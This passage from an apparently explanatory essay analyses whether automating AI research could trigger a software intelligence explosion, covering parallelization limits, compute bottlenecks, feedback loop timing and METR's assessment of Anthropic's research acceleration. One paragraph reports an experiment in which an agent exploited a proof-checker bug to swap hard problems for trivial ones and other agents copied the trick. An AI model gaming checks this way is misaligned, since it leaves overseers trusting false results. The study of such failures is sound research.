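Task length is also a doubtful measure of difficulty. A senior researcher may decide in an hour which of ten experiments to run, using judgement built up over ten years. By Tadepalli's measure, AI automates that decision long before it can do a tedious two-week programming job. If research contains many short tasks that need rare judgement, the human-only share is larger than he estimates and may shrink much more slowly.

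The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. All its chips run AI researchers, so a shortage of experiments can never slow progress. The 49% therefore does not account for one of the main reasons to expect a software loop to fade.

The objection about Radford also applies within each task. Tadepalli treats quality and cost as interchangeable there, so doing a task outstandingly well is equivalent to doing it adequately at low cost. He admits that his criticism of the standard model still applies at this level, but thinks the assumption is easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. That seems right for fixing bugs but wrong for choosing research directions, which may be the task on which exceptional researchers differ most from ordinary ones.

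As a result, the model leaves out AI with far better research taste than any person, meaning better judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes a similar simplification by treating research taste and software engineering as one skill. It notes that takeoff could be faster than its model predicts if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient. AI Futures Project's model includes a second phase in which this happens. So Tadepalli's model may be too pessimistic about taste and too optimistic about experiments, and it doesn't show which error is larger.

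### A rate instead of a line

Tadepalli's model partly supports the single-system account. In the model, no number of weaker copies can do certain work, and a company can get past it only with a better model. But this limit applies to one task at a time. An explosion depends on how quickly the human-only share shrinks as research accumulates. It does not require a system that can do everything or an automated share, α, above some critical level, and α does not appear in either of the conditions for an explosion.

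With σ at 0.61, each doubling of cumulative research has to automate at least 24% of the work that people still do. If people do 40 of every 100 hours, a doubling must cut that to about 30.5 hours or less. If they do four, it must cut that to about three or less. On Tadepalli's central estimate, a doubling would automate 61% of the remaining work, cutting the 40 hours to about 16.

A company that has automated more of its research can therefore be further from an explosion. Suppose AI does 90% of the research at one company, but each doubling of cumulative research automates only 10% of what remains. The work that still needs people will eventually limit that company's progress. A second company has automated only half of its research, but each doubling automates 60% of the remainder. If its AI also improves in efficiency fast enough, its progress can keep accelerating.

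A steady rate like this would not hold if most of the remaining tasks needed the same missing ability, as in the earlier example of AI that cannot judge which experiments are worth running. Suppose the automated share stays at 50% until AI labour reaches 10,000, and then a new model gains the missing ability and can do 99% of the tasks. Research capacity would jump from 5.9 to 7,780, about 1,300-fold. One new system would have set off the acceleration, and the jump would be so large because so many copies were already available. If AI labour had been 100, the same new ability would have raised research capacity 18-fold.

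A large supply of copies does not rule out a threshold in the abilities of one system, and it can increase the effect of crossing one. Much depends on whether the remaining work requires one missing ability or many separate ones. Research taste is the usual candidate for a single missing ability, but the evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's ideas, and another that found weaknesses in both taste and execution. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. Yet GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Current systems seem to lack several abilities, which makes a piecemeal handover more likely than a single jump, although one missing ability could still delay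 most of the work.

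## What limits the gain from more copies and faster thinking?

Even if AI could do every research task, a million AI researchers might do less than a million times the work of one. Some would repeat what others had done, some would wait for results, and all would share the same chips for their experiments. The growth equation accounts for repetition through the duplication effect, λ, but sets no upper limit on how fast progress can be. With λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so a year's progress would take a little over two hours, far less time than it takes to train a leading model. Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford could not make unlimited progress in five minutes.

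### Copies and speed

More copies help with work that divides into independent parts, such as trying a thousand settings for a small training run. Faster thinking helps when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof or the search for an obscure bug.

Suppose a project has ten rounds, each with a day of thinking followed by a day-long experiment, and each round depends on the last result. One researcher needs 20 days. Ten copies can finish ten such projects in 20 days but can't finish any of them sooner. A single copy that thinks ten times as fast finishes in 11 days, and one that thinks infinitely fast still needs ten, because the experiments take as long as before.

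Copies could shorten the project by running later experiments before earlier results are in. But if each result could lead to any of ten next experiments, running two rounds at once takes 11 experiments, three rounds take 111, and all ten take more than a billion.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on whether a crash programme could produce AGI, applies the same distinction to large human projects. Extra money speeds up a project most when researchers can try several approaches to each obstacle at once, and least when they have to solve the problems in order. Copies also need equipment, since a thousand agents sharing one robot would mostly be waiting for their turn. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each AI agent had its own robot, and adding more agent-robot pairs sharply cut the time the agents took to find a reliable way to train the robots.

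### A ceiling on useful effort

A company that doubles everything in its factory can make at least twice as many goods. If it doubles its research staff, both halves may invent the same thing, and the second copy of an idea adds almost nothing. The economist Phil Trammell thinks growth models have neglected this problem. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the models, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is the software Anthropic developed for running teams of agents.

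At any given time, this technology limits how much research effort a project can use. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

In his model, effective research effort is the effort available or the effort the project can use at once, whichever is smaller. If a laboratory's AI workforce could supply 10,000 times as much effort as its human staff, but the laboratory could coordinate only 1,000 times as much, nine-tenths of the AI workforce would add nothing.

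Research can also raise the ceiling, and Trammell distinguishes three cases by how fast it rises:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual models still hold.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

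In the growth equation with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the AI workforce and makes progress 7% faster. Once the laboratory reaches the ceiling, progress keeps accelerating only if the ceiling rises by more than 78% with each doubling of efficiency. A 90% rise makes progress 4% faster each time, while a 50% rise makes it about 10% slower.

In Trammell's model, therefore, an r below one still rules out a software intelligence explosion, but an r above one no longer guarantees it. How fast the ceiling rises is an empirical question that researchers have barely studied.

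Trammell gives two reasons for the ceiling in AI research. The first is that experiments have what he calls serial depth, because some calculations in training have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one shorter. The second is that researchers have to coordinate, and a million of them are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

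AI systems doing research may coordinate much better than people, since they can copy what they know directly. Trammell therefore thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-time increase in the limit on how much effort a laboratory can use at once. If the new limit were a thousand times the effort then in use, the AI workforce could double about ten times before reaching it. The limit would matter little early in an explosion, though it might matter a great deal later. Trammell expects that automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion.

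### What happens when agents work together

The most systematic comparison of single agents and teams is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google (2025). They tested 180 configurations, combining nine models, four sets of tasks and five ways of working (a single agent and four kinds of team). Teams and single agents had the same total budget.

Teams did best at financial analysis, where different agents can study a company's revenue, costs and market at the same time. A team with a coordinator scored 0.63, compared with 0.35 for a single agent, a gain of 81%. On planning tasks based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Each item an agent crafts changes which materials are left, so the work is hard to divide, and messages between agents left less of the budget for thinking. Agents that did not communicate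 at all did worst, scoring 0.17 compared with the single agent's 0.57.

Teams also helped less as the single agent got better. Once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45% of the tasks, adding others tended to help little or do harm. If that held for research, coordination would help less as models improved. But single agents averaged above 45% only on the planning tasks and a set of office tasks, which were also where the best teams improved least on a single agent. With only four sets of tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of ability from the effect of how the work divides.

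Kim and colleagues also gave teams and single agents equal budgets, to test whether splitting a fixed amount of work among three or four agents is better than giving it all to one. A laboratory with a million AI researchers would be adding effort, so even a poorly organised team might get more done than one agent.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) ran four agents in parallel on four research and engineering problems. On a programming contest problem, their average best score was 21% higher than a single agent's, but it rose only another 1.2% over the second half of their budget. On improving the training of a small language model, four agents did no better than one. Communication between the agents did not prevent the plateau.

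One limit is that agents get stuck on their early ideas. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found that separate runs of the same agent level off at very different scores, and that a lot of extra computing power doesn't close the gap. To address this, they periodically stopped the agent, gave its files to several copies with empty conversation histories, and continued from the best copy. Across 13 long tasks, this scored 44% higher than using the same computing power to run separate agents and keep the best result. So the plateau depends at least partly on how people organise the agents, and better organisation can raise it.

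Agents that share notes can still duplicate work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared notes while rewriting a software library, yet both built the same two features within 13 minutes. One had announced its plan for the second feature, but the other would have learned of it only by rereading the right note. Giving agents different roles seems to help. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had specialised roles wrote chip code with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than independent agents' code.

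Isolation also makes it harder to combine discoveries. *AutoScientists* (2026) compared a coordinated team with six isolated agents on training a small language model. The isolated agents found improvements that did not fit together, and the best agent achieved about 72% of the team's reduction in error. But the team ran 71 experiments and the isolated agents ran 50, which may explain part of the difference.

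*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes by far the largest population of AI researchers, about ten thousand of which have worked under institutions modelled on human science. A few hundred lead researchers compete for computing power by writing proposals, and each winner directs a group of about a hundred agents. A person asked them to improve the main stage of language-model training, without suggesting how. One group reported that building a model up from a smaller trained one gave the same quality with about 30% less computing power. Other groups tested the claim and did not all agree.

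This is a real research result from a very large population of agents. But most of the early work converged on one technique, so a thousand agents might have found the same improvement. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their population with another way of organising the work on the same chips.

Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. METR suggests this is because an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, so its first run finds the easiest ones and leaves less for the second. METR tested agents on NanoGPT, another small language model whose training people compete to speed up. After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated that the agents were better value than human researchers only on budgets up to a limit of $0 to about $3,000, depending on the agent's model.

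### Copies that share their mistakes

People in a group can correct some of each other's errors because they tend to make different ones, but copies of one model often make the same error. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, then N copies reduce random error only as much as N/(1+(N−1)ρ) independent researchers would. With a correlation of 0.2, 30 copies are equivalent to 4.4 independent researchers, and a million copies are equivalent to five.

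*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 small open models in teams of up to 30 copies. On questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, averaging the copies' answers reduced the error by only about 6%, because most of the error came from biases that all the copies shared. On school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one copy was right rose from 34% with one copy to 54% with 30. Voting captured almost none of that gain, so extra copies help far more when a computer can pick out the right answer. When copies could revise their answers after seeing the others', adding one other copy helped as much as adding 29.

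The models in these tests were small, and most of them had to answer before reasoning. Stronger models may be no less prone to shared errors. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which used the card game Hanabi, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were all wrong at once 1.66 times as often as their accuracy and the difficulty of the cases would predict. Two weaker models showed no such excess. Mixing different models may help less as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors with one another.

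Trammell remarks that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, their lack of variety could slow research. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell doesn't expect this limit to last, because developers can reshape a neural network far more easily than anyone can reshape a brain. Further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

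### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A growing AI workforce can keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips if thinking harder can make up for a shortage of experiments, but otherwise the extra thinking is wasted.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Tadepalli applied it to research tasks, but here it describes labour and computing power. If σ is above one, the two can largely replace each other. If it is below one, research needs both, and adding labour cannot raise research output beyond a limit set by the chips.

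Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is above one, a fully automated loop accelerates under the usual condition that r exceeds one. If σ is below one, the loop keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. They consider this condition fairly implausible, since it would let a fixed number of human researchers set off an explosion without any AI.

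One estimate of σ is based on the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The method is to see how a company responds when computing power gets cheaper relative to wages. If it buys much more computing power per employee, computing power and employees are probably substitutes. This gave a σ of 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power, because leading models get larger each year, so a realistic test of a new idea needs more computing power too. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

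The same facts can give both answers. Suppose the price of computing power halves, wages stay the same, and a company buys four times as much computing power per researcher. The company seems to be replacing labour readily, and σ is 2. But suppose a leading model now also takes four times as much computing power. A test at that scale costs twice as much as before, and the company still runs the same number of tests per researcher. If we measure tests instead of computing power, σ is zero, because the company hasn't responded to the higher price.

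We can't tell from the data which of these readings is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also insecure, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below one, when they calculated the price of computing power another way.

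Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out what a value below one would mean. The table shows how much faster software would improve if research labour grew and computing power stayed fixed, based on the paper's formula, which gives labour and computing power equal weight.

| σ | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
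|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Estimates from other parts of the economy imply a top speed between 2 and 100 times the present pace. Forethought considers a top speed below 10 times implausible for AI research and thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, chips limit progress much less early in an explosion than later. The economic estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a millionfold increase is very speculative.

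The main argument for a high limit on research speed is that researchers can get more out of the same chips. They can run smaller experiments and extrapolate from the results, choose experiments more carefully, and stop failing ones early. Better algorithms also mean that experiments need less computing power, so a laboratory that doubles the efficiency of its software can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

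A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't make more of those possible, because the largest models keep advancing too. Forethought answers that the world has been able to run fewer such experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow down. That is good evidence against a very strict limit. But a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reported in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an article published by Epoch AI, that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. Both could be true if small experiments are enough for most improvements but not for the biggest ones.

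Better researchers would also waste fewer experiments. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one. The median answer was six times. This gives some support to the single-system account. One system with excellent judgement would still have to wait for results, but it could make every experiment more valuable, which a thousand average copies might not.

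METR's NanoGPT runs suggest that chips could become the main limit early. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so free AI labour would have cut the cost by only about 10% to 30%. METR thinks its set-up ran experiments inefficiently, and free labour would presumably save a larger share in a more efficient one.

### When the limits slow an explosion and when they stop it

If a limit rises fast enough as AI improves, it slows an explosion but doesn't stop it. A fixed limit eventually stops the acceleration, but large gains can come first. Suppose software efficiency doubles every year today, and automation immediately raises the pace of progress to its maximum, 32 times today's. With β at 0.5, each doubling then takes 41% longer than the last. The first five doublings, a 32-fold gain, would take about four months, and the next five about two years. If the maximum were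 twice today's pace, the first five would take more than five and a half years, which few people would call an explosion.

A larger supply of chips would ease the limit they place on research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which higher output funds more research. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

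Overcoming a coordination limit could also make progress jump. Suppose the laboratory with 10,000 times the labour of its human staff can use only a tenth of it. If someone finds a way to organise the whole workforce, effective research labour rises tenfold at once, and with λ at 0.6 progress becomes about four times as fast. From outside, this would look as if a new model had crossed a threshold, though the laboratory would be running the same models on the same chips.

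## How much does the time round the loop matter?

More copies and faster thinking both increase how much research a laboratory can do. How quickly that research builds on itself also depends on generation time and feedback density. Generation time is how long one round of improvement takes, from when AI systems start work on a better system to when that system starts work itself. Feedback density is the number of informative results researchers get in a given time. Suppose two laboratories each train a new leading model every three months, but between training runs one can test a thousand ideas on small models and the other only ten. They have the same generation time, but the first will know far more about what to put into its next model.

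The growth equation leaves out both quantities. It assumes that improvements take effect at once, so its solution reaches infinity on a definite date whenever r is above one. Ord shows that the infinity disappears if each round takes a fixed time.

### Very fast growth and infinite growth

Growth is exponential if the percentage gain each month stays the same, and faster than exponential if that percentage keeps rising without limit. Ord calls faster-than-exponential growth singular if it passes every finite level before a certain date. A milder kind stays finite on every date. If feedback were instantaneous, only a narrow range of equations would produce this milder kind, and Ord would have treated it as little more than a curiosity.

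Real feedback loops work in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from the speaker it feeds, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short for most people to notice, but in AI research they can last months or years.

If every round of the loop takes three months, only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains are. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some fixed minimum length.

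Even if each round of the loop takes months, capability can grow very quickly if the gains per round are large. For example, if capability started at 2 on some scale and squared every three months, it would reach 65,536 after one year and a 78-digit number after two.

Under his theorem, a stepwise process reaches infinity in a finite time only if two conditions both hold. The rounds must get shorter fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the total gains must have no upper limit.

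Suppose the first round takes 12 months, the second half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on. A hundred rounds then take about five years, and 10,000 rounds take nearly ten. The total time grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite, even if each round multiplies it by an enormous and rising factor. But if the second round takes a quarter as long as the first, the third a ninth, and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into 20 months. Capability could then reach infinity even if the gains shrank from 1 to a half, a third, a quarter and so on, because their sum still grows without limit. Singular growth therefore depends mainly on how quickly the rounds shorten, and the size of the gains hardly matters.

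Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, got a similar result by adding a fixed delay to the growth equation. They used Chan and colleagues' central estimate of r, about 1.39, and assumed software efficiency initially doubles roughly every four and a half months. If improvements take effect at once, efficiency becomes infinite in less than 17 months. If each improvement takes three months to reach the AI workforce, efficiency never becomes infinite, but in the long run its logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software that was a thousand times its starting efficiency would reach a million times 6.4 months later, and a trillion times after another 6.4 months. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

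### Solomonoff's doublings

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff worked out an early example of shrinking rounds. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then run on computers that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computers would be infinitely fast.

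Solomonoff's original argument, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is closer to the research-capacity model. He distinguished the first machine with roughly human problem-solving ability from a population of machines as capable as the whole community of computer scientists. He thought it should take not much more than ten years to build ten thousand copies of the first machine, enough to match that community. He argued that the cost of computing would then halve every two years instead of every four.

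Solomonoff then assumed that people would keep spending money on more AI computers. If a year's spending at the starting price bought as much capacity as the whole human community, his equations reached infinity in about four and a half years. If it bought a hundredth as much, they took more than 21 years. He read such infinities as a sign that the equations no longer hold. In his central case, he predicted only that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years.

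Suppose that in the simplified version no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes three months. After four years, when computer speed would have become infinite without this minimum, computers are only 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed rises 16-fold a year.

The steady growth rate eventually reached depends very strongly on the shortest possible time round the loop. Halving that time squares the yearly growth factor.

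| Shortest possible round | Yearly growth if every round is a doubling |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 2-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold |
| 3 months | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold |

Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely, and he sketches how an intelligence explosion would then unfold. Before AI contributes much, human research improves AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds are about as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as AI approaches some ceiling.

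In the example with a three-month minimum, growth climbs from 41% a year to 16-fold a year and then stays there. Suppose there is room for about 40 doublings, roughly Forethought's guess for software. If we ignore the slowdown near the ceiling, the first four take just under four years and the other 36 take nine years. Nearly all of the improvement would therefore come after growth had stopped accelerating.

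The ceiling could be far below the highest possible intelligence. Ord lists several things that could impose a lower ceiling, including the limits of neural networks or silicon chips, gaps in the training data, and limitations inherited from the AI that started the process. Two explosions could therefore end at quite different levels of intelligence.

### How long real loops take

An AI agent can take just seconds to redesign its own scaffolding, the software around a model that manages its tools and breaks up its tasks. Training a new leading model takes about three months. Ord expects a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the most advanced chips, to take decades, which is roughly a hundred million times as long as changing some scaffolding.

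Post-training, the further training a model gets after its initial training, is usually much quicker than training a new model. But Genewein and colleagues report that this stage has begun to use as much computing power as initial training, or more, so a loop that relies on post-training may not stay short.

Ord argues that the fastest loop won't set the pace, because the fast loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffolding around an unchanged model will probably find some improvements and then run out. If better scaffolding could at most double a model's research output, the agent might find that whole gain in a day and then have to wait three months for the next model. The fast loop makes each round of the slow loop more productive, but the rounds still take three months.

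AI could also shorten the slow loop. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep shortening generation times by making each new model quicker to train, but did not suggest this could continue indefinitely. Ord expects such gains to stop at some limit. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, adds that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next. A better model might lengthen it if the developer uses the savings for a longer training run or has to test the result more carefully.

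The minimum time needed to produce a new generation of AI limits takeoff speed in both accounts. The fastest single-system scenarios, such as Yudkowsky's extreme example of superintelligence five seconds after a discovery, require an AI that can change its core abilities without a long training run. If every large improvement takes three months of training, even a system far better than any human researcher couldn't finish a successor sooner, though the successor might be a much bigger advance. Running more copies wouldn't eliminate this delay, because some training steps can't start until earlier ones have finished.

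### What each round teaches

Short rounds are useful only if researchers can tell which changes were improvements. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new training method raises the share of tasks a model completes from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has to test each method on about 1,560 tasks. If these are coding problems with automatic tests, that might take an afternoon. But if each task is a research project that takes three months to produce a result, and the laboratory has enough chips for 100 projects at a time, the comparison takes nearly eight years. Adding AI researchers without adding chips wouldn't shorten it unless they thought of a better test.

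Some of AI's most impressive self-improvement depended on answers that a computer could check. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by learning from games against itself. The rules determined who won each game, so the program could produce as much reliable feedback as its chips allowed. Developers now train language models similarly, using reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a computer checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests.

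Much recent progress has relied on this method, and Ord warns that performance may plateau in work that a computer can't score cleanly. Even unlimited computing power might not help there, at least with current designs and training. A software explosion could then reach its limit with AI that is very cheap and superhuman at mathematics, but still no better than people at some things.

Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the Evaluation Problem. To keep improving beyond the human level, AI would need frequent, numerical feedback that measures general ability, still works for systems that outperform people, and keeps pace as those systems improve. Nobody knows how to provide such feedback. Genewein and colleagues consider this problem one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement, which could stall without good feedback or even make AI worse.

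AI systems are hard to evaluate, partly because they reach top scores on new tests faster and faster. If two models both get every question right, the scores can't show which is better. Also, once AI surpasses the human level, people have no better solutions of their own to compare with the AI's. They may still be able to judge some of its work, but not quickly enough to guide millions of fast AI researchers.

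Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 changes to a model, of which only 10 help. An automatic check approves all 10, but also 5% of the rest. The laboratory then adopts about 60 changes, of which only one in six is an improvement. With ten times as many researchers making proposals of the same quality, it would adopt about 600, and the proportion that help would be the same. Whether each round of the loop makes the model better or worse depends on how much harm the other changes do.

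The odds get worse if the AI searches for whatever the check will approve. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and other agents quickly picked up the trick. Some agents pointed this out, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. A laboratory that looked only at the checker's verdicts would have counted the swapped problems as solved.

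Possible remedies include having AI systems write new tests, compete against each other, or set problems for other systems to solve. A laboratory could also judge its AI by an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, which is much harder to exhaust than a fixed test. But discoveries are rare, so the feedback would be slow and noisy. More plentiful feedback tends to measure something narrower than what people care about.

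The Evaluation Problem is probably less serious at the start of an explosion than later. To show that a new algorithm runs the same model on half the chips, researchers only have to compare its answers with the old version's. This kind of gain enlarges the AI workforce without requiring any test of superhuman ability. Many other goals in AI research, such as faster training, are also easy to measure. Feedback is much poorer on whether a model has become a better judge of research directions. An explosion could therefore begin with rapid gains in efficiency and slow down when further progress depended on abilities that nobody could measure well.

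When feedback is sparse, a single system with excellent judgement is more valuable because it would need fewer experiments to reach the same conclusion. But an AI would have to learn that judgement, and the same shortage of feedback would make that harder.

### What a growth curve can show

Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues for a year, the measure rises about 310-fold. Ord points out that a growth rate which rises by a fixed amount each month never makes the measure infinite, though many people would think this pattern was heading that way.

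He concludes that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because the outcome depends on the whole future path. Faster growth later can make up for slow growth now, and a loop that is accelerating today may be about to reach its shortest possible round. In Solomonoff's simplified series, an observer would see the same doublings for the first 45 months with or without the three-month minimum. Over the next three months, computers would become infinitely fast without the minimum, but only double in speed with it.

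Measuring the returns is still useful. Ord would count returns above break-even as evidence for an explosion and returns below it as evidence against, but he would also consider whether the returns are rising and how far the generation time could fall. He wants leading companies to report their generation times. If the returns are close to break-even, tiny differences determine what happens next, and the available measures are too rough to detect them.

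The choice of measure can also create a false alarm. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the average time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability. If a system goes from failing once in 100 hours to once in 1,000 hours to never, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but it has only become perfectly reliable at one set of tasks. Ord notes that it might still be bad at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas.

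Even an observer with perfect records might detect an explosion late. Li and colleagues imagine one who sees every improvement as it happens, knows how often improvements came at the start, and must decide whether progress is steady or accelerating in one particular way. They use the version of their model without a delay and allow a 5% chance of error. If each improvement makes AI 1% better, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which takes about six and a half months and leaves about ten months before the model reaches infinity. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but they take more than 17 months and leave less than two months. People outside AI companies mostly see finished models, which arrive in a few large steps.

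## Do measurements show a jump or a steady rise?

The closest look inside an AI company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on staffing, AI use, the computing power used to train models, and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

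The main public measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. Other ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

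The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier figures understated its progress, which would make the later speed-up look too large. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

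METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

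Readers cannot check the 80% because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. The agreement between the two estimates adds little support for either, since both come from Anthropic's data.

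METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". This finding is the assessment's best evidence for the research-capacity model, because progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up a good deal while people were still doing the most important work, whereas Loosemore and Goertzel expected growth as usual until a qualified AGI existed.

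### One big step or a steeper climb

A ratio of 1.9 compares two averages, and different paths can produce it. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after. The pace may have jumped to 19 at the start of that year and stayed there, climbed evenly from 10 to 28, or stayed at 10 all year while one exceptional model added nine points at once. The current pace would be 19 on the first path, 28 on the second and 10 on the third.

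In the spring of 2026, it looked plausible that a single model explained the apparent speed-up in AI progress. Two months after the company's previous release, Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, which showed a large jump in hacking ability. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether a lasting acceleration had begun. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. So if Mythos explained the whole speed-up, the measurements would show a jump that the feedback loop of AI improving AI had not caused.

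Later data make a single step less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could support a single step at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. But Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend, and adding the most recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The pace may instead have changed suddenly or gradually, and a year of models is too little data to tell which.

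### How much faster are the researchers?

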